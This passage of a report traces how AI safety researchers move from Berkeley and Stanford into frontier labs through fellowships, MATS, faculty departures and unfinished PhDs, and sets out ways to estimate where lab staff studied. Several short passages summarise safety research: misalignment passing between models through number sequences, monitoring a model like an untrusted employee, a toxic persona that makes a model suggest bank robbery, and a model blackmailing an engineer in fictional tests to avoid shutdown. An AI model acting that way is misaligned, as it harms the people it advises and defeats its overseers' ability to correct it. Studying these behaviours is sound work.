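Writing a paper together serves much the same purpose as an internship, without anyone having to change employers. Steinhardt and Christiano both worked at OpenAI after co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as students. Burns later joined Anthropic, whose co-founder Jared Kaplan had helped with his 2022 paper. When Anthropic first advertised its fellowship, it mentioned that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators.

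This is probably the route that most favors Berkeley and Stanford. It depends on someone at the lab answering an email, and a student is much more likely to get an answer if their advisor used to work there or taught someone who does now.

CHAI's internship brought people from other universities to Berkeley for a few months of research with a mentor at the center. Alex Turner was one of these interns, and he counts as a Berkeley alumnus because he later did a postdoc there.

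In 2018 OpenAI started OpenAI Fellows, a six-month apprenticeship for people new to machine learning. It later ran a six-month salaried residency for strong researchers and engineers from other fields. Neither was a safety program, but both reached people the Berkeley network would have missed, since a physicist or software engineer with no AI papers has no AI professor to recommend them.

### MATS

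MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a nonprofit program based mainly in Berkeley that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. It began in the winter of 2021–22 in partnership with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. By the time it advertised its summer 2026 round, MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

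The summer program lasted 12 weeks, and fellows took part in Berkeley, in London or remotely. They received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. MATS then added a 10-week autumn round as it moved to three rounds a year.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, or roughly one in 18. It was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each mentor to do it. The selection had three stages:

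1. Applicants described their background and motivation. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. Language models scored the rest against written criteria. For the main technical track, research skills counted for 50 percent, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. About 600 people went on.
3. Those 600 chose particular mentors, who ranked their own applicants.

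The software also multiplied the research skills score by 1 if a person's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring field and 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If three applicants each earned 80 out of 100 on everything before this adjustment, the one with a direct match would keep a total of 80. The one from a neighboring field would get 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 80, or 74, and the one from a distant field would get 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 80, or 64.

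Under that formula, a doctoral student at CHAI or in Steinhardt's group would usually get the full multiplier for an alignment project, while a better student in a department where nobody studies alignment would not, even though the formula doesn't mention universities. In the last stage, mentors can also favor applicants they already know. Steinhardt is on MATS's list of mentors.

MATS also overlaps with the universities as a source of people. According to MATS, 48 percent of its 63 participants in the winter of 2023 to 2024 were studying for a degree. A Berkeley doctoral student who spends a summer at MATS and then joins Anthropic belongs in both the university's total and the program's.

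### Where MATS alumni go

MATS most often advertises that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, a figure it bases on people who finished before 2025. The figure covers safety work anywhere, including at nonprofits and governments, so it is a poor guide to how many went to the three labs. About 10 percent had co-founded safety startups, and this group may overlap with the 80 percent.

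In an earlier survey, MATS found three alumni who described their work as making models more capable. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two combined it with alignment.

In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS alumni most often said the program had given them better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The survey covers only the 123 alumni who chose to reply. Three of these four benefits are things a student at Berkeley or Stanford gets from an advisor. For someone at a university without those contacts, the introductions MATS provides may be more valuable than its training.

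The organization has since added a residency for people who don't want to join a lab, or don't want to join one yet. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists up to 30 places a year, each lasting six to 24 months and paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year, which is far more than a postdoc normally earns.

### Fellowships paid for by the labs

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team announced $10 million in grants for outside research. Most of the program was for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, but graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment and could stay at their own universities, so living near San Francisco was no advantage. Applications closed in February 2024. Three months later OpenAI dissolved the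 Superalignment team, which probably made it harder to hire the people it was funding.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is much more closely linked to jobs. It has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, for four months each. Anthropic staff propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Anthropic's job advertisement lists Nicholas Carlini, who has a PhD from Berkeley, among the possible mentors for security projects. Applicants don't need a PhD, a published paper or machine learning experience.

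One project studied what the fellows called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The sequences contained no reference to owls, but the second model came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior could pass between models in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. The finding matters to labs because they often train new models on text from old ones.

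Pay and computing budgets vary a good deal between programs. The monthly figures below convert weekly or total amounts where necessary.

| Program | Length | Pay per month | Computing per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI superalignment fellowship, 2024 | 1 year | $6,250 | $6,250, including other research costs |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,400, plus housing and meals | $4,300 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000, plus housing and meals | $8,000 |
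| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $16,700 | About $15,000 |

OpenAI began its own safety fellowship in September 2026. The first group finishes in February 2027, so there is no hiring rate yet.

### How many fellows Anthropic hired

More than 40 percent of the first group joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety, according to an earlier Anthropic advertisement. By autumn 2026, the figure for all past groups was over 35 percent. At that rate, 200 people would yield about 70 hires in under two years, more than Google DeepMind's entire AGI safety team in 2024. The real number may be lower, because some of the 200 could still have been in the program.

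cleverhack repeats an estimate from a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants got in. The two rates imply that about one applicant in 180 gets a job at the company, though this is only a rough guide because they come from different rounds.

Anthropic chose the fellows from a very large pool, partly for their ability to do exactly this work, and might have hired some of them without the program. The 35 percent hiring rate therefore doesn't measure how many fellows became suitable hires because of the program. Anthropic tells applicants that it doesn't guarantee offers.

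The program is more open to people outside California than an internship at OpenAI was in 2016. Fellows can use a workspace in Berkeley or London or, according to the job-board listing *AI Safety Fellow*, work remotely from the US, Britain or Canada. Still, a lot of this activity happens in Berkeley, where MATS has its offices. So does Constellation, a research center whose five-month Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month. A researcher with "Berkeley, 2025" on their résumé may never have attended the university, and a careless count would include them as an alumnus.

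### Professors who left in 2026

Labs also recruit professors. The best-known Berkeley case of 2026 is Jelani Nelson, a theoretical computer scientist who chaired the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, where most of BAIR's faculty work. Anthropic confirmed that he had joined its pretraining team. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* points out that Berkeley announced he was stepping down as chair to begin industrial leave, which keeps his post open. Some accounts said instead that he was resigning his professorship.

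Nelson therefore adds nothing to Berkeley's share of the safety teams. He isn't on one, and his doctorate is from MIT.

The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors in 2026 who had left or taken leave. It roughly estimated that four leading AI companies had more than 80 current and former professors between them, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Arizona State professor Subbarao Kambhampati joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a meme among academics.

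Few of the departures with a known destination were to safety teams. The clearest exception is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that he said he was about to join OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the top prize in mathematics. She also reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three economists since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. At Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones would be away for the year. The school's dean, Sarah Soule, admitted that she worried about losing faculty (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

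Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford's computer science department for Meta in July, according to a list of departures that The Information compiled and 张 summarized in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. The list also has Maissam Barkeshli going to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California going to Google DeepMind on academic leave.

### What happens to their students

A professor who works at an AI lab can be a student's best introduction to it, as Abbeel was at OpenAI. But Dragan's students don't seem to have followed her to Google DeepMind.

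Whether students benefit probably depends on whether the professor keeps teaching. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time before ChatGPT was released, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). This let them do research for the company and keep training graduate students. A New York University professor told Fortune that competition for talent had made such arrangements rarer, but other professors had seen no change.

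When a professor takes a full-time job elsewhere, students who stay behind must find a new advisor or keep one who is busy with another job. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. It was unclear in July whether Koyejo would teach at all after his move.

Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer science professor, thinks the effects of the year's departures are far more serious than most people realize. He would like professors to go into industry, learn things they couldn't learn on campus, and bring them back to the classroom. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have hardly any equipment.

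Some evidence supports him. 爱范儿 cites a 2026 working paper that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that about 70 percent of those who moved to companies were still in industry five years later. People on leave have a job to go back to, so they may return at a higher rate. But the paper also found that people under 40 were about six times as likely as older colleagues to leave a university, and younger professors have the most years of advising ahead of them.

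They will also be harder to replace. In 2011, about 41 percent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry and about 41 percent into academia. By 2022, 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia.

### The argument over leaving

The usual defense is that some research can't be done at a university. When Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety work at the frontier. Academic labs built about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and under 10 percent in the 2020s, so researchers who want to study how the newest models behave during training have to work somewhere that trains them.

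High industry pay is harder to defend on those grounds. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) mentions an extreme case, a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Among the top 1 percent of AI researchers, annual pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies, but from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

Critics say the public loses open research when academics move to companies. Researchers who make the move permanently publish 65 percent fewer papers a year on average, while their patents rise by 530 percent, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, is particularly worried about open models, because most of the people who leave go to companies that keep their models closed.

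The second loss is of independent experts. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Stanford's Bharat Chandar warn that society may run short of people who understand AI well enough to govern it and don't work for the companies that sell it. The labs' researchers use models that are months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor. Academics who turn down lab jobs, as Frazier and Chandar did, give up that access. Some observers quoted by Tiku also worry that company money can distort what researchers study.

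The average that critics cite on open research is less worrying for safety teams than for industry as a whole, because the safety teams at all three labs publish a good deal. The critics have a stronger case on independence, because nobody at a company, however honest, can be a disinterested judge of its models.

Safety research also depends less on being inside a lab than is sometimes claimed. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, which university groups can use too, and more than 65 percent of the fellows have published their work from the program. The main thing a university group lacks is the fellows' computing budget of $15,000 a month.

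## Leaving a PhD unfinished for a lab

Unlike a professor on leave, a doctoral student who joins a lab before finishing may have no position to return to. "She left her PhD for OpenAI" can describe several arrangements. Some students take formal leave, which pauses the degree but keeps their place at the university. Others give up the degree for good, or finish the thesis while working at the lab. It can take years to tell which of these happened, because a student on leave may never return and an apparent dropout may eventually hand in a thesis.

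### Who left and who finished

No Berkeley or Stanford student is confirmed to be on formal leave with a safety team at any of the three labs. The clearest case of formal leave is at Princeton, where Danqi Chen, whose group works on language models, lists Howard Yen as a current doctoral student on leave at Anthropic. Yen started the doctorate after finishing a master's at Princeton in 2024, so the leave came early in the degree. The list doesn't give Yen's team, which may have nothing to do with safety.

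Collin Burns probably left Berkeley without a doctorate. He was in his second year when he published his work on knowledge in language models, and he was at OpenAI by the end of 2023, too early to have finished at the usual pace. Fortune named him among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, and he joined Anthropic that December. A bibliography of his work has no thesis from 2022 or later, though such databases miss many theses. His own site lists papers but no degree. He may have taken a formal leave first and let it lapse. Either way, he counts as someone who began a doctorate at Berkeley, not as a graduate.

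The evidence on Lawrence Chan is better. His public profiles seem to disagree, but each was probably accurate when it was written. The Center for Human-Compatible AI directory lists him as working at METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, from January 2023 while also pursuing a Berkeley PhD. METR's *Lawrence Chan* describes his doctoral studies in the past tense and lists degrees only from the University of Pennsylvania. By November 2026, his profile on the forum LessWrong, under the name LawrenceC, listed Berkeley and METR as former affiliations and placed him at Cal OES, California's emergency services office. He seems to have left Berkeley without the PhD, but for a nonprofit, so he does not add to the count of students who left for a lab.

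Joshua Achiam finished his Berkeley PhD while working full-time at OpenAI. According to his site, *Just Josh*, his dissertation was on exploration and safety in reinforcement learning. That was close to his work at the company, but he still took more than three years after joining to finish. Eric Wallace also finished his doctorate after joining OpenAI.

John Schulman had less of his doctorate left to do when he helped found OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Is Joining Anthropic* repeats a CNBC story that he got the degree in 2016 and had worked only at OpenAI since.

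Adam Gleave helped found FAR AI, which is not one of the three labs, before he finished his PhD at Berkeley in 2023. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* dates FAR AI's founding to 2022.

### Reasons to leave

The most common argument for leaving is that powerful AI may be only a few years away, so a student who waits for a degree could miss the years when safety research matters most. A thesis can also go out of date, even if powerful AI is further off. In December 2024 Chan wrote that many research projects that were conceptual in 2022 had become empirical. A student who had planned a theoretical thesis in 2022 would have been less than halfway through it by then.

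Access to a lab's models is a stronger reason to leave a PhD for some projects than for others. Burns's 2022 experiments at Berkeley used models that any university could download. A year later at OpenAI, he and his colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from much weaker models, which no student outside the company could have done. As a student he had wanted to study problems as similar as possible to those that superhuman models would pose, so he had an obvious reason to want access to OpenAI's strongest model.

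Colleagues can also be a reason to leave. Chan thought that Anthropic had become the central place for AI safety researchers by late 2024. He also noticed that mentors were spending more time on their own research while more newcomers wanted help. A student may therefore get more guidance at a lab than from a busy professor.

Staying to finish a PhD also means giving up pay. Fortune (2026) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were said to be offering top AI researchers cash packages in the high six and seven figures. At $800,000 a year, a student who stayed two more years would lose $1.6 million in pay, minus a small stipend. Most new hires won't get an offer like that, but even much lower salaries are far above what a university pays its students.

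Some employers push students to leave before they finish. *年薪600万抢AI博士，读书不如“进厂炼丹”？* (陈, 2026) describes a company recruiter in China who advised a professor's students to give up their degrees and start work immediately. One critic compared this to draining a pond to catch the fish.

Figures in the same article support finishing the PhD first, at least financially. ByteDance's recruitment program for top graduates paid about 1.5 million yuan a year in 2024 and more than 6 million for some core jobs in 2026. A student who spent those two years finishing could have started on four times the salary, though nobody could have counted on that in 2024.

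### Reasons to finish

A doctorate keeps an academic career open even after someone joins a company. All six students who finished doctorates in Danqi Chen's group from 2024 to 2026 are at companies, but two will become professors. Mengzhou Xia, now at OpenAI, will join Carnegie Mellon, and Tianyu Gao, now at Meta, will join UC San Diego. Computer science departments rarely hire professors without doctorates, so Burns or Chan would find it much harder to do the same.

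Finishing a PhD also gives a student time to go deeply into one question. Companies change their priorities faster than universities do. Within about a year, Google reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that led to a Nobel Prize, according to 爱范儿's summary of a Financial Times report. A Google vice president replied that the science team had widened its work and hadn't changed direction. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Burns joined, closed after ten months.

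But the depth comes from doing the work, and students are giving some of that work to AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, found AI-generated writing in 29 percent of the US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. Graduates whose dissertations contained it were more likely to go into industry than others from the same program and year. AI writing may not be the cause, because students who have already decided on a company job may care less about the thesis. If so, they would also gain less from staying to finish it.

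Publishing is less of a problem than students might fear, at least on safety teams. A company can stop a paper, which a university normally can't, but since 2022 Burns has published one paper from Berkeley and three after leaving. Students who joined a capabilities team would probably have more trouble publishing.

Frazier and Chandar's warning about a shortage of independent experts covers students as well as professors. Most AI graduates go into industry anyway, so finishing a doctorate doesn't ensure that a student stays independent, but it does provide a realistic alternative to a company job.

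Visa rules may determine whether a foreign student can leave a PhD for a lab. The usual American student visa depends on enrollment. Under long-standing rules, a graduate in science or engineering can normally work for up to three years before needing a work visa. A student who quits partway has no new degree to qualify them for this, though a master's earned along the way may be enough.

### A calculation with guessed numbers

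Many of these reasons come down to how useful a student would be in each place, and for how long. Suppose that:

- The student needs two more years to finish.
- A year of safety work is worth 1 unit at the university and 2 at the lab.
- A doctorate makes each later year at the lab 10 percent more useful, or 2.2 units, because the graduate knows more and has more say over projects.
- After T years, safety work no longer matters, because researchers have solved the main problems or because it is too late.
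- The lab will still want to hire the student in two years.

A student who leaves now contributes 2T units. One who finishes first contributes 2 units at the university and then 2.2 × (T − 2) at the lab. If T is 5, the student contributes 10 units by leaving now and 8.6 by finishing first.

A student could also take the job now and spend a fifth of the next two years on the thesis. That gives a total of 3.2 units over those two years and 2.2 a year after that. The lab being twice as useful is a guess, so the last column of the table shows how much more useful it would have to be for leaving the PhD to match finishing it first.

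| Years until safety work stops mattering (T) | Leave now | Finish first | Finish while employed | Lab's usefulness needed to justify leaving, relative to the university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 1.18 times |
| 10 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 1.67 times |
| 20 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 10 times |

With these numbers, leaving beats finishing first if T is under 12 years. More generally, let k be the lab's usefulness relative to the university and g the improvement from having the degree. Leaving beats finishing first when

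2(k − 1) > g × k × (T − 2)

The left side is what the student gains by spending the next two years at the lab, and the right side is what the degree would have added afterwards. If the lab is no more useful than the university, k is 1 and the left side is zero, so leaving can't be the better choice even if powerful AI is three years away. If the degree adds nothing, g is zero and the arrival date of powerful AI makes no difference.

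The decision therefore depends on how much more useful the student's work is assumed to be at the lab than in the PhD. The date only determines how large that difference has to be to justify leaving. A student who argues "AI is five years away, so I have to go" is also assuming that the lab is the better place to work.

Uncertainty about the date favors finishing. Suppose a student thinks T is equally likely to be 3 or 20. The totals rise at a constant rate with T, so the student can use the average, 11.5 years. The lab would then have to be about 1.9 times as useful to justify leaving, compared with only 1.05 times if the student were sure of the earlier date.

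Finishing while employed does well in the table because it combines an early start at the lab with the degree. With these numbers, it beats leaving outright once T is more than 6 years. But the assumption that finishing takes a fifth of the student's time for two years may be too optimistic, since Achiam needed longer. A thesis written in the evenings also may not give the same depth as one written full-time.

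The calculation is also only as good as the student's guess about usefulness, which is easy to get wrong. Chan left METR in 2023 to work on interpretability and returned in August 2024. He later called leaving a reasonable choice at the time but "a mistake ex post", because he had undervalued METR's resources and how much he could do there. A second-year student comparing a university with a lab she has never seen has much less to go on than Chan, an experienced researcher judging an organization he had worked for.

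The degree's value is also uncertain. Chan thought that the ability to produce machine learning results quickly was a major part of getting hired at Anthropic as a junior researcher. If so, the degree itself may add little inside a lab, and most of the 10 percent would have to come from what the student learns in the last two years.

### How many students leave

There is no public count of students who left a doctorate for a lab's safety team. Burns is the only probable case identified from Berkeley or Stanford. The true number is almost certainly higher, since people who leave early are harder to trace than graduates.

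Dropping out of a doctorate is common for reasons unrelated to AI. The Council of Graduate Schools followed American and Canadian students who started in the 1990s and found that about 57 percent finished within ten years. The completion rate in computer science was well below that. Those figures are old, but they suggest that departures to safety teams would be hard to spot in a department's totals. If 50 students start each year and 20 never finish, two who left for labs would barely affect the total.

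The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become a computer science professor at Boston University, was weighing student applicants' qualifications against the chance that they would soon leave for a company. If other professors do the same, students who leave early may make it harder for later applicants who are obviously interested in the labs to get a place.

Larger datasets have the same problem. Gross and colleagues linked nearly all US science and engineering doctorates from 2019 to 2026 to the graduates' later jobs, but they started from finished dissertations, so their data omit anyone who never filed one. Achiam, who graduated in 2021, would count as a new graduate entering industry, although he had worked at OpenAI since 2017.

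## How to estimate where safety researchers studied

To estimate what share of a safety team studied at Berkeley or Stanford, it makes more sense to start with the team's members and find out where they studied than to start with a list of finished dissertations. No frontier lab publishes a staff list with degrees, so anyone making the estimate has to piece it together from papers, university pages and personal sites.

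### From a list of people to a percentage

The work has five steps:

1. Pick a team and a date. "OpenAI's safety staff" is too vague for a company that has reorganized those staff so often. "OpenAI's interpretability team in June 2025" is specific enough for someone else to check.
2. List the people on the team, using a source that has nothing to do with universities. A list that starts from Berkeley's alumni pages will find only Berkeley alumni.
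3. Look up each person's education, preferably on a thesis record or a university page.
4. Sort the people into finished doctorates, unfinished doctorates, postdocs, people who trained elsewhere, and unknowns.
5. Report the number of unknowns along with the result.

For Sam Toyer, a single page from CHAI covers his degree, employer and team. Most people take two or three pages, which often disagree.

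Suppose the list has n people, of whom k are known alumni and u are unknown. If none of the unknowns is an alumnus, the team share is k/n. If all of them are, it is (k + u)/n. So

k/n ≤ team share ≤ (k + u)/n

If 6 of 40 people are known alumni and 10 have unknown backgrounds, the share of alumni is between 15 and 40 percent. The range is 25 percentage points wide, which is the number of unknowns divided by the total number of people. Finding out where one more of the 10 studied always narrows it by 2.5 points, because an alumnus raises the bottom of the range and anyone else lowers the top.

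The formula works only if the list includes the whole team. If the list covers only n of the team's N members, the missing people also count as unknowns, and the range becomes k/N to (k + u + N − n)/N. If those 40 people came from a team of 60, the share could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent.

A common shortcut is to leave out people whose education is unknown and divide by the rest, which gives 6 out of 30, or 20 percent. This is reasonable only if the people left out are similar to those whose education is easy to find, and they often aren't.

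### What goes wrong with each source

| Source | Good evidence of | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists | Who worked on a project | Omit staff who don't publish; include outsiders and people who have left |
| Advisors' and research centers' pages | Who supervised whom | Current jobs are often out of date |
| Dissertation records | A finished degree and its advisor | Omit employers and anyone who left early |
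| Data from LinkedIn | Broad patterns among many people | Can mix bachelor's degrees with doctorates; depend on what people choose to post |
| Automated databases | Names worth checking | Wrong employers and missing degrees |

The employer in a researcher's record is usually less reliable than the doctorate, because people change jobs. LLMpeople lists John Schulman at OpenAI, and Stanford HAI's *John Schulman* lists him at Anthropic, but he had left both companies by February 2025. The two pages give the same doctorate, from Berkeley.

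University pages go out of date in the same way. The Center for Human-Compatible AI directory still lists the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to join Princeton in July 2018, and its entry for Dragan doesn't mention Google DeepMind. Researchers also let their own pages go out of date. Dupré la Tour, a research scientist at OpenAI, has an online résumé that lists his Berkeley postdoc as running from 2019 to the "present".

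Dissertation records are better, though not perfect. Berkeley's 2026 list, *Ph.D. Dissertations*, includes Ruchir Rastogi twice. It also names John Wawrzynek as Josh Kang's advisor, while BAIR Blog's *2026 BAIR Graduate Showcase* names John Canny. That kind of mismatch would distort a count by advisor but not by university.

The automated database LLMpeople makes more serious mistakes. Its page *University of California, Irvine* lists Carl Vondrick, a Columbia professor, under Anthropic. The database also lists Max Tegmark under Anthropic. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, according to his entry, so anyone relying on the database would wrongly count him as a Berkeley PhD at Anthropic. According to its *Public Atlas*, LLMpeople covers researchers whom the labs' reports made visible, which may be how outsiders get in.

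A researcher's summary on the LLMpeople database can omit where they studied. Long Ouyang's mentions only two companies before OpenAI, although he was both a doctoral student and a postdoc at Stanford. The database's university pages list anyone with that school in their "educational path", so they include people who only earned a bachelor's degree there.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* uses LinkedIn, Google Scholar and university websites to study where AI researchers come from. It records each person's undergraduate university as a rough guide to their home country. Toyer would count toward Australia, where he was an undergraduate, and Deep Ganguli would count toward Berkeley. The tracker also excludes people whose undergraduate university can't be found and, where possible, authors who work purely in industry. These choices may suit a study of migration between countries, but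 they would make a count of lab staff unreliable.

### A graduate share from BAIR's class of 2026

The share of a university group's graduates who join a lab is easier to work out than the share of a lab's team who studied in that group, because the group can list its graduates. The BAIR Blog introduced 33 new PhDs in 2026, giving each one's advisor and a short description of their research. Twenty-one also said what they would do next, and three of those named a frontier lab.

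| Graduate | Advisors | Research | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanlin Zhu | Stuart Russell, Jiantao Jiao | Reasoning in language models | OpenAI |
| Lisa Dunlap | Joseph Gonzalez, Trevor Darrell | Auditing generative models | Anthropic |
| Niklas Lauffer | Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia | AI safety and reinforcement learning | Google DeepMind |

That is 9 percent of the class, or 14 percent of the 21 who gave a destination. Two of the 21 didn't name an employer. Grace Luo wrote only that she would be a research scientist in industry, and Devin Guillory was looking for people to build AI systems with. Without those two, the share is 16 percent.

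The formula also works for graduate shares. Twelve people left the line out and two named no employer, so there are 14 unknowns and the share going to these labs is between 9 and 52 percent. The true figure is probably much closer to 9 percent, because several of the 12 had worked on subjects such as proteins, medical records or self-driving vehicles, and one was already recruiting for a startup.

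The share depends heavily on which companies count as frontier labs. One graduate was going to xAI, one to Mistral and one to Thinking Machines. Including those three companies would double the share to 18 percent.

None of the three graduates named a safety team, so the confirmed share for safety teams is zero. Lauffer is the most likely to join one, because his research included testing for risks when several AI agents interact. If he did, the share would be 3 percent. Dunlap's work on diagnosing how models behave could be just as useful to a product team. Zhu also had Russell as an advisor but studied reasoning, which mainly makes models more capable.

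The showcase is not a complete list of graduates either. It omits Alexander Pan, whose 2026 thesis was on misalignment in AI agents, and includes only 11 of the 48 people in *Ph.D. Dissertations*. Many of the other 37 worked on subjects such as power converters and medical implants and don't belong in a count of AI graduates, but the 37 also include Jessy Lin, who studied language agents under Klein and Dragan, and two of Abbeel's robotics students. Lauffer is in the showcase but not in *Ph.D. Dissertations*.

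The class is so small that one person can noticeably change the share. If the showcase had included Pan and he had joined one of the three labs, the share would have been 12 percent instead of 9.

### Three papers and their authors

The author lists of three recent safety papers can stand in for staff lists when estimating what share of a team studied at Berkeley or Stanford, although the papers required quite different groups of people.

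*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, meaning harms for which no single person or AI system is at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, the lab tries to train an aligned model. As a second line of defense, it monitors the model and restricts its access, much as a company would with an employee it didn't trust. The paper covers security as well as alignment and has 30 authors.

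*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a specialized interpretability paper by nine authors at OpenAI, examines why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They separated the model's internal activations into 2.1 million components and looked for those that had become more active. The component with the strongest effect was one they called a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehavior, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made them misbehave less.

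The most recent of the three papers, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is from Anthropic and has 11 authors. It describes attempts to train Claude not to misbehave in fictional tests where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test.

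None of the 50 people is on more than one of these papers. Ten of them can be classified from other evidence:

- Rohin Shah and Scott Emmons finished doctorates at Berkeley, and Samuel Bowman finished one at Stanford.
- Olivia Watkins began a doctorate at Berkeley. Watkins, in *Olivia Grace Watkins*, gives 2019 as the year she started, but she wrote the page as a student, so it can't settle whether she finished. CHAI's directory has her among its former doctoral students, which makes a finished degree likely but doesn't prove it.
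- Alex Turner and Tom Dupré la Tour were postdocs at Berkeley.
- Anca Dragan, Tom Everitt and Jan Leike earned doctorates elsewhere, and Chris Olah has no degree.

The other 40 remain unknown. Neel Nanda is one of them, because a database entry that lists no doctorate is weak evidence that he doesn't have one. Noah Goodman is another. He shares a name with the Stanford professor who advised Ouyang, but even if he is the same person, being a professor there wouldn't make him a Stanford alumnus.

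### How the result moves

The table counts Berkeley and Stanford together. Each column of alumni includes the people in the column before it.

| Paper | Authors | Finished doctorates | Plus unfinished or unconfirmed | Plus postdocs | Unknown | Range with all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 10 to 93 percent |
| OpenAI | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 22 to 100 percent |
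| Anthropic | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 to 82 percent |
| All three | 50 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 12 to 92 percent |

The confirmed share of all 50 authors is 6 percent if only finished doctorates count. Including Watkins raises it to 8 percent, and including the two postdocs as well raises it to 12 percent, twice the share for finished doctorates alone. At OpenAI, the broadest rule raises the confirmed share from zero to 22 percent.

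Postdocs are a weaker sign of a university's influence than PhDs. Dupré la Tour, like Turner, had trained elsewhere, in his case with a doctorate in Paris. At Berkeley he worked in Jack Gallant's neuroscience lab, where he modeled how the brain responds to images and language. That work may well have helped him analyze a language model's activations, but it wasn't safety research.

Five of the six alumni are from Berkeley and only Bowman is from Stanford, but this is weak evidence that Berkeley supplied more people. Berkeley's safety researchers are unusually easy to identify because CHAI has a public directory, and Stanford has no equivalent.

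A range of 12 to 92 percent is correct but too wide to be useful. Dropping the unknowns would give 60 percent (6 out of 10), which is almost certainly wrong. Most of the ten are senior or well known, or appear in a Berkeley directory, so they are a poor sample of the other 40.

Dan Mossing is an example of how much one unknown can change a lab's share. He leads OpenAI's interpretability team and used to be a neuroscientist, according to MATS's *Dan Mossing*. LLMpeople's *Daniel Mossing* lists Berkeley and New York University as past affiliations. If he did his doctorate at one and a postdoc at the other, he would count toward Berkeley, and OpenAI's confirmed share would rise to 33 percent. But an affiliation can also be a staff job or a bachelor's degree, so he stays among the unknowns.

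Checking all 40 would be best. A quicker option is to draw 20 at random and search thoroughly for where each one studied. If four of the 20 turned out to be alumni, the best estimate for all 40 would be eight, which makes 14 alumni among the 50 authors, or 28 percent. Allowing for chance, the true share would probably be between 20 and 40 percent, a much more useful range. The draw has to be random, because checking the most familiar names first would produce another unrepresentative sample.

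### Why three papers are not a census

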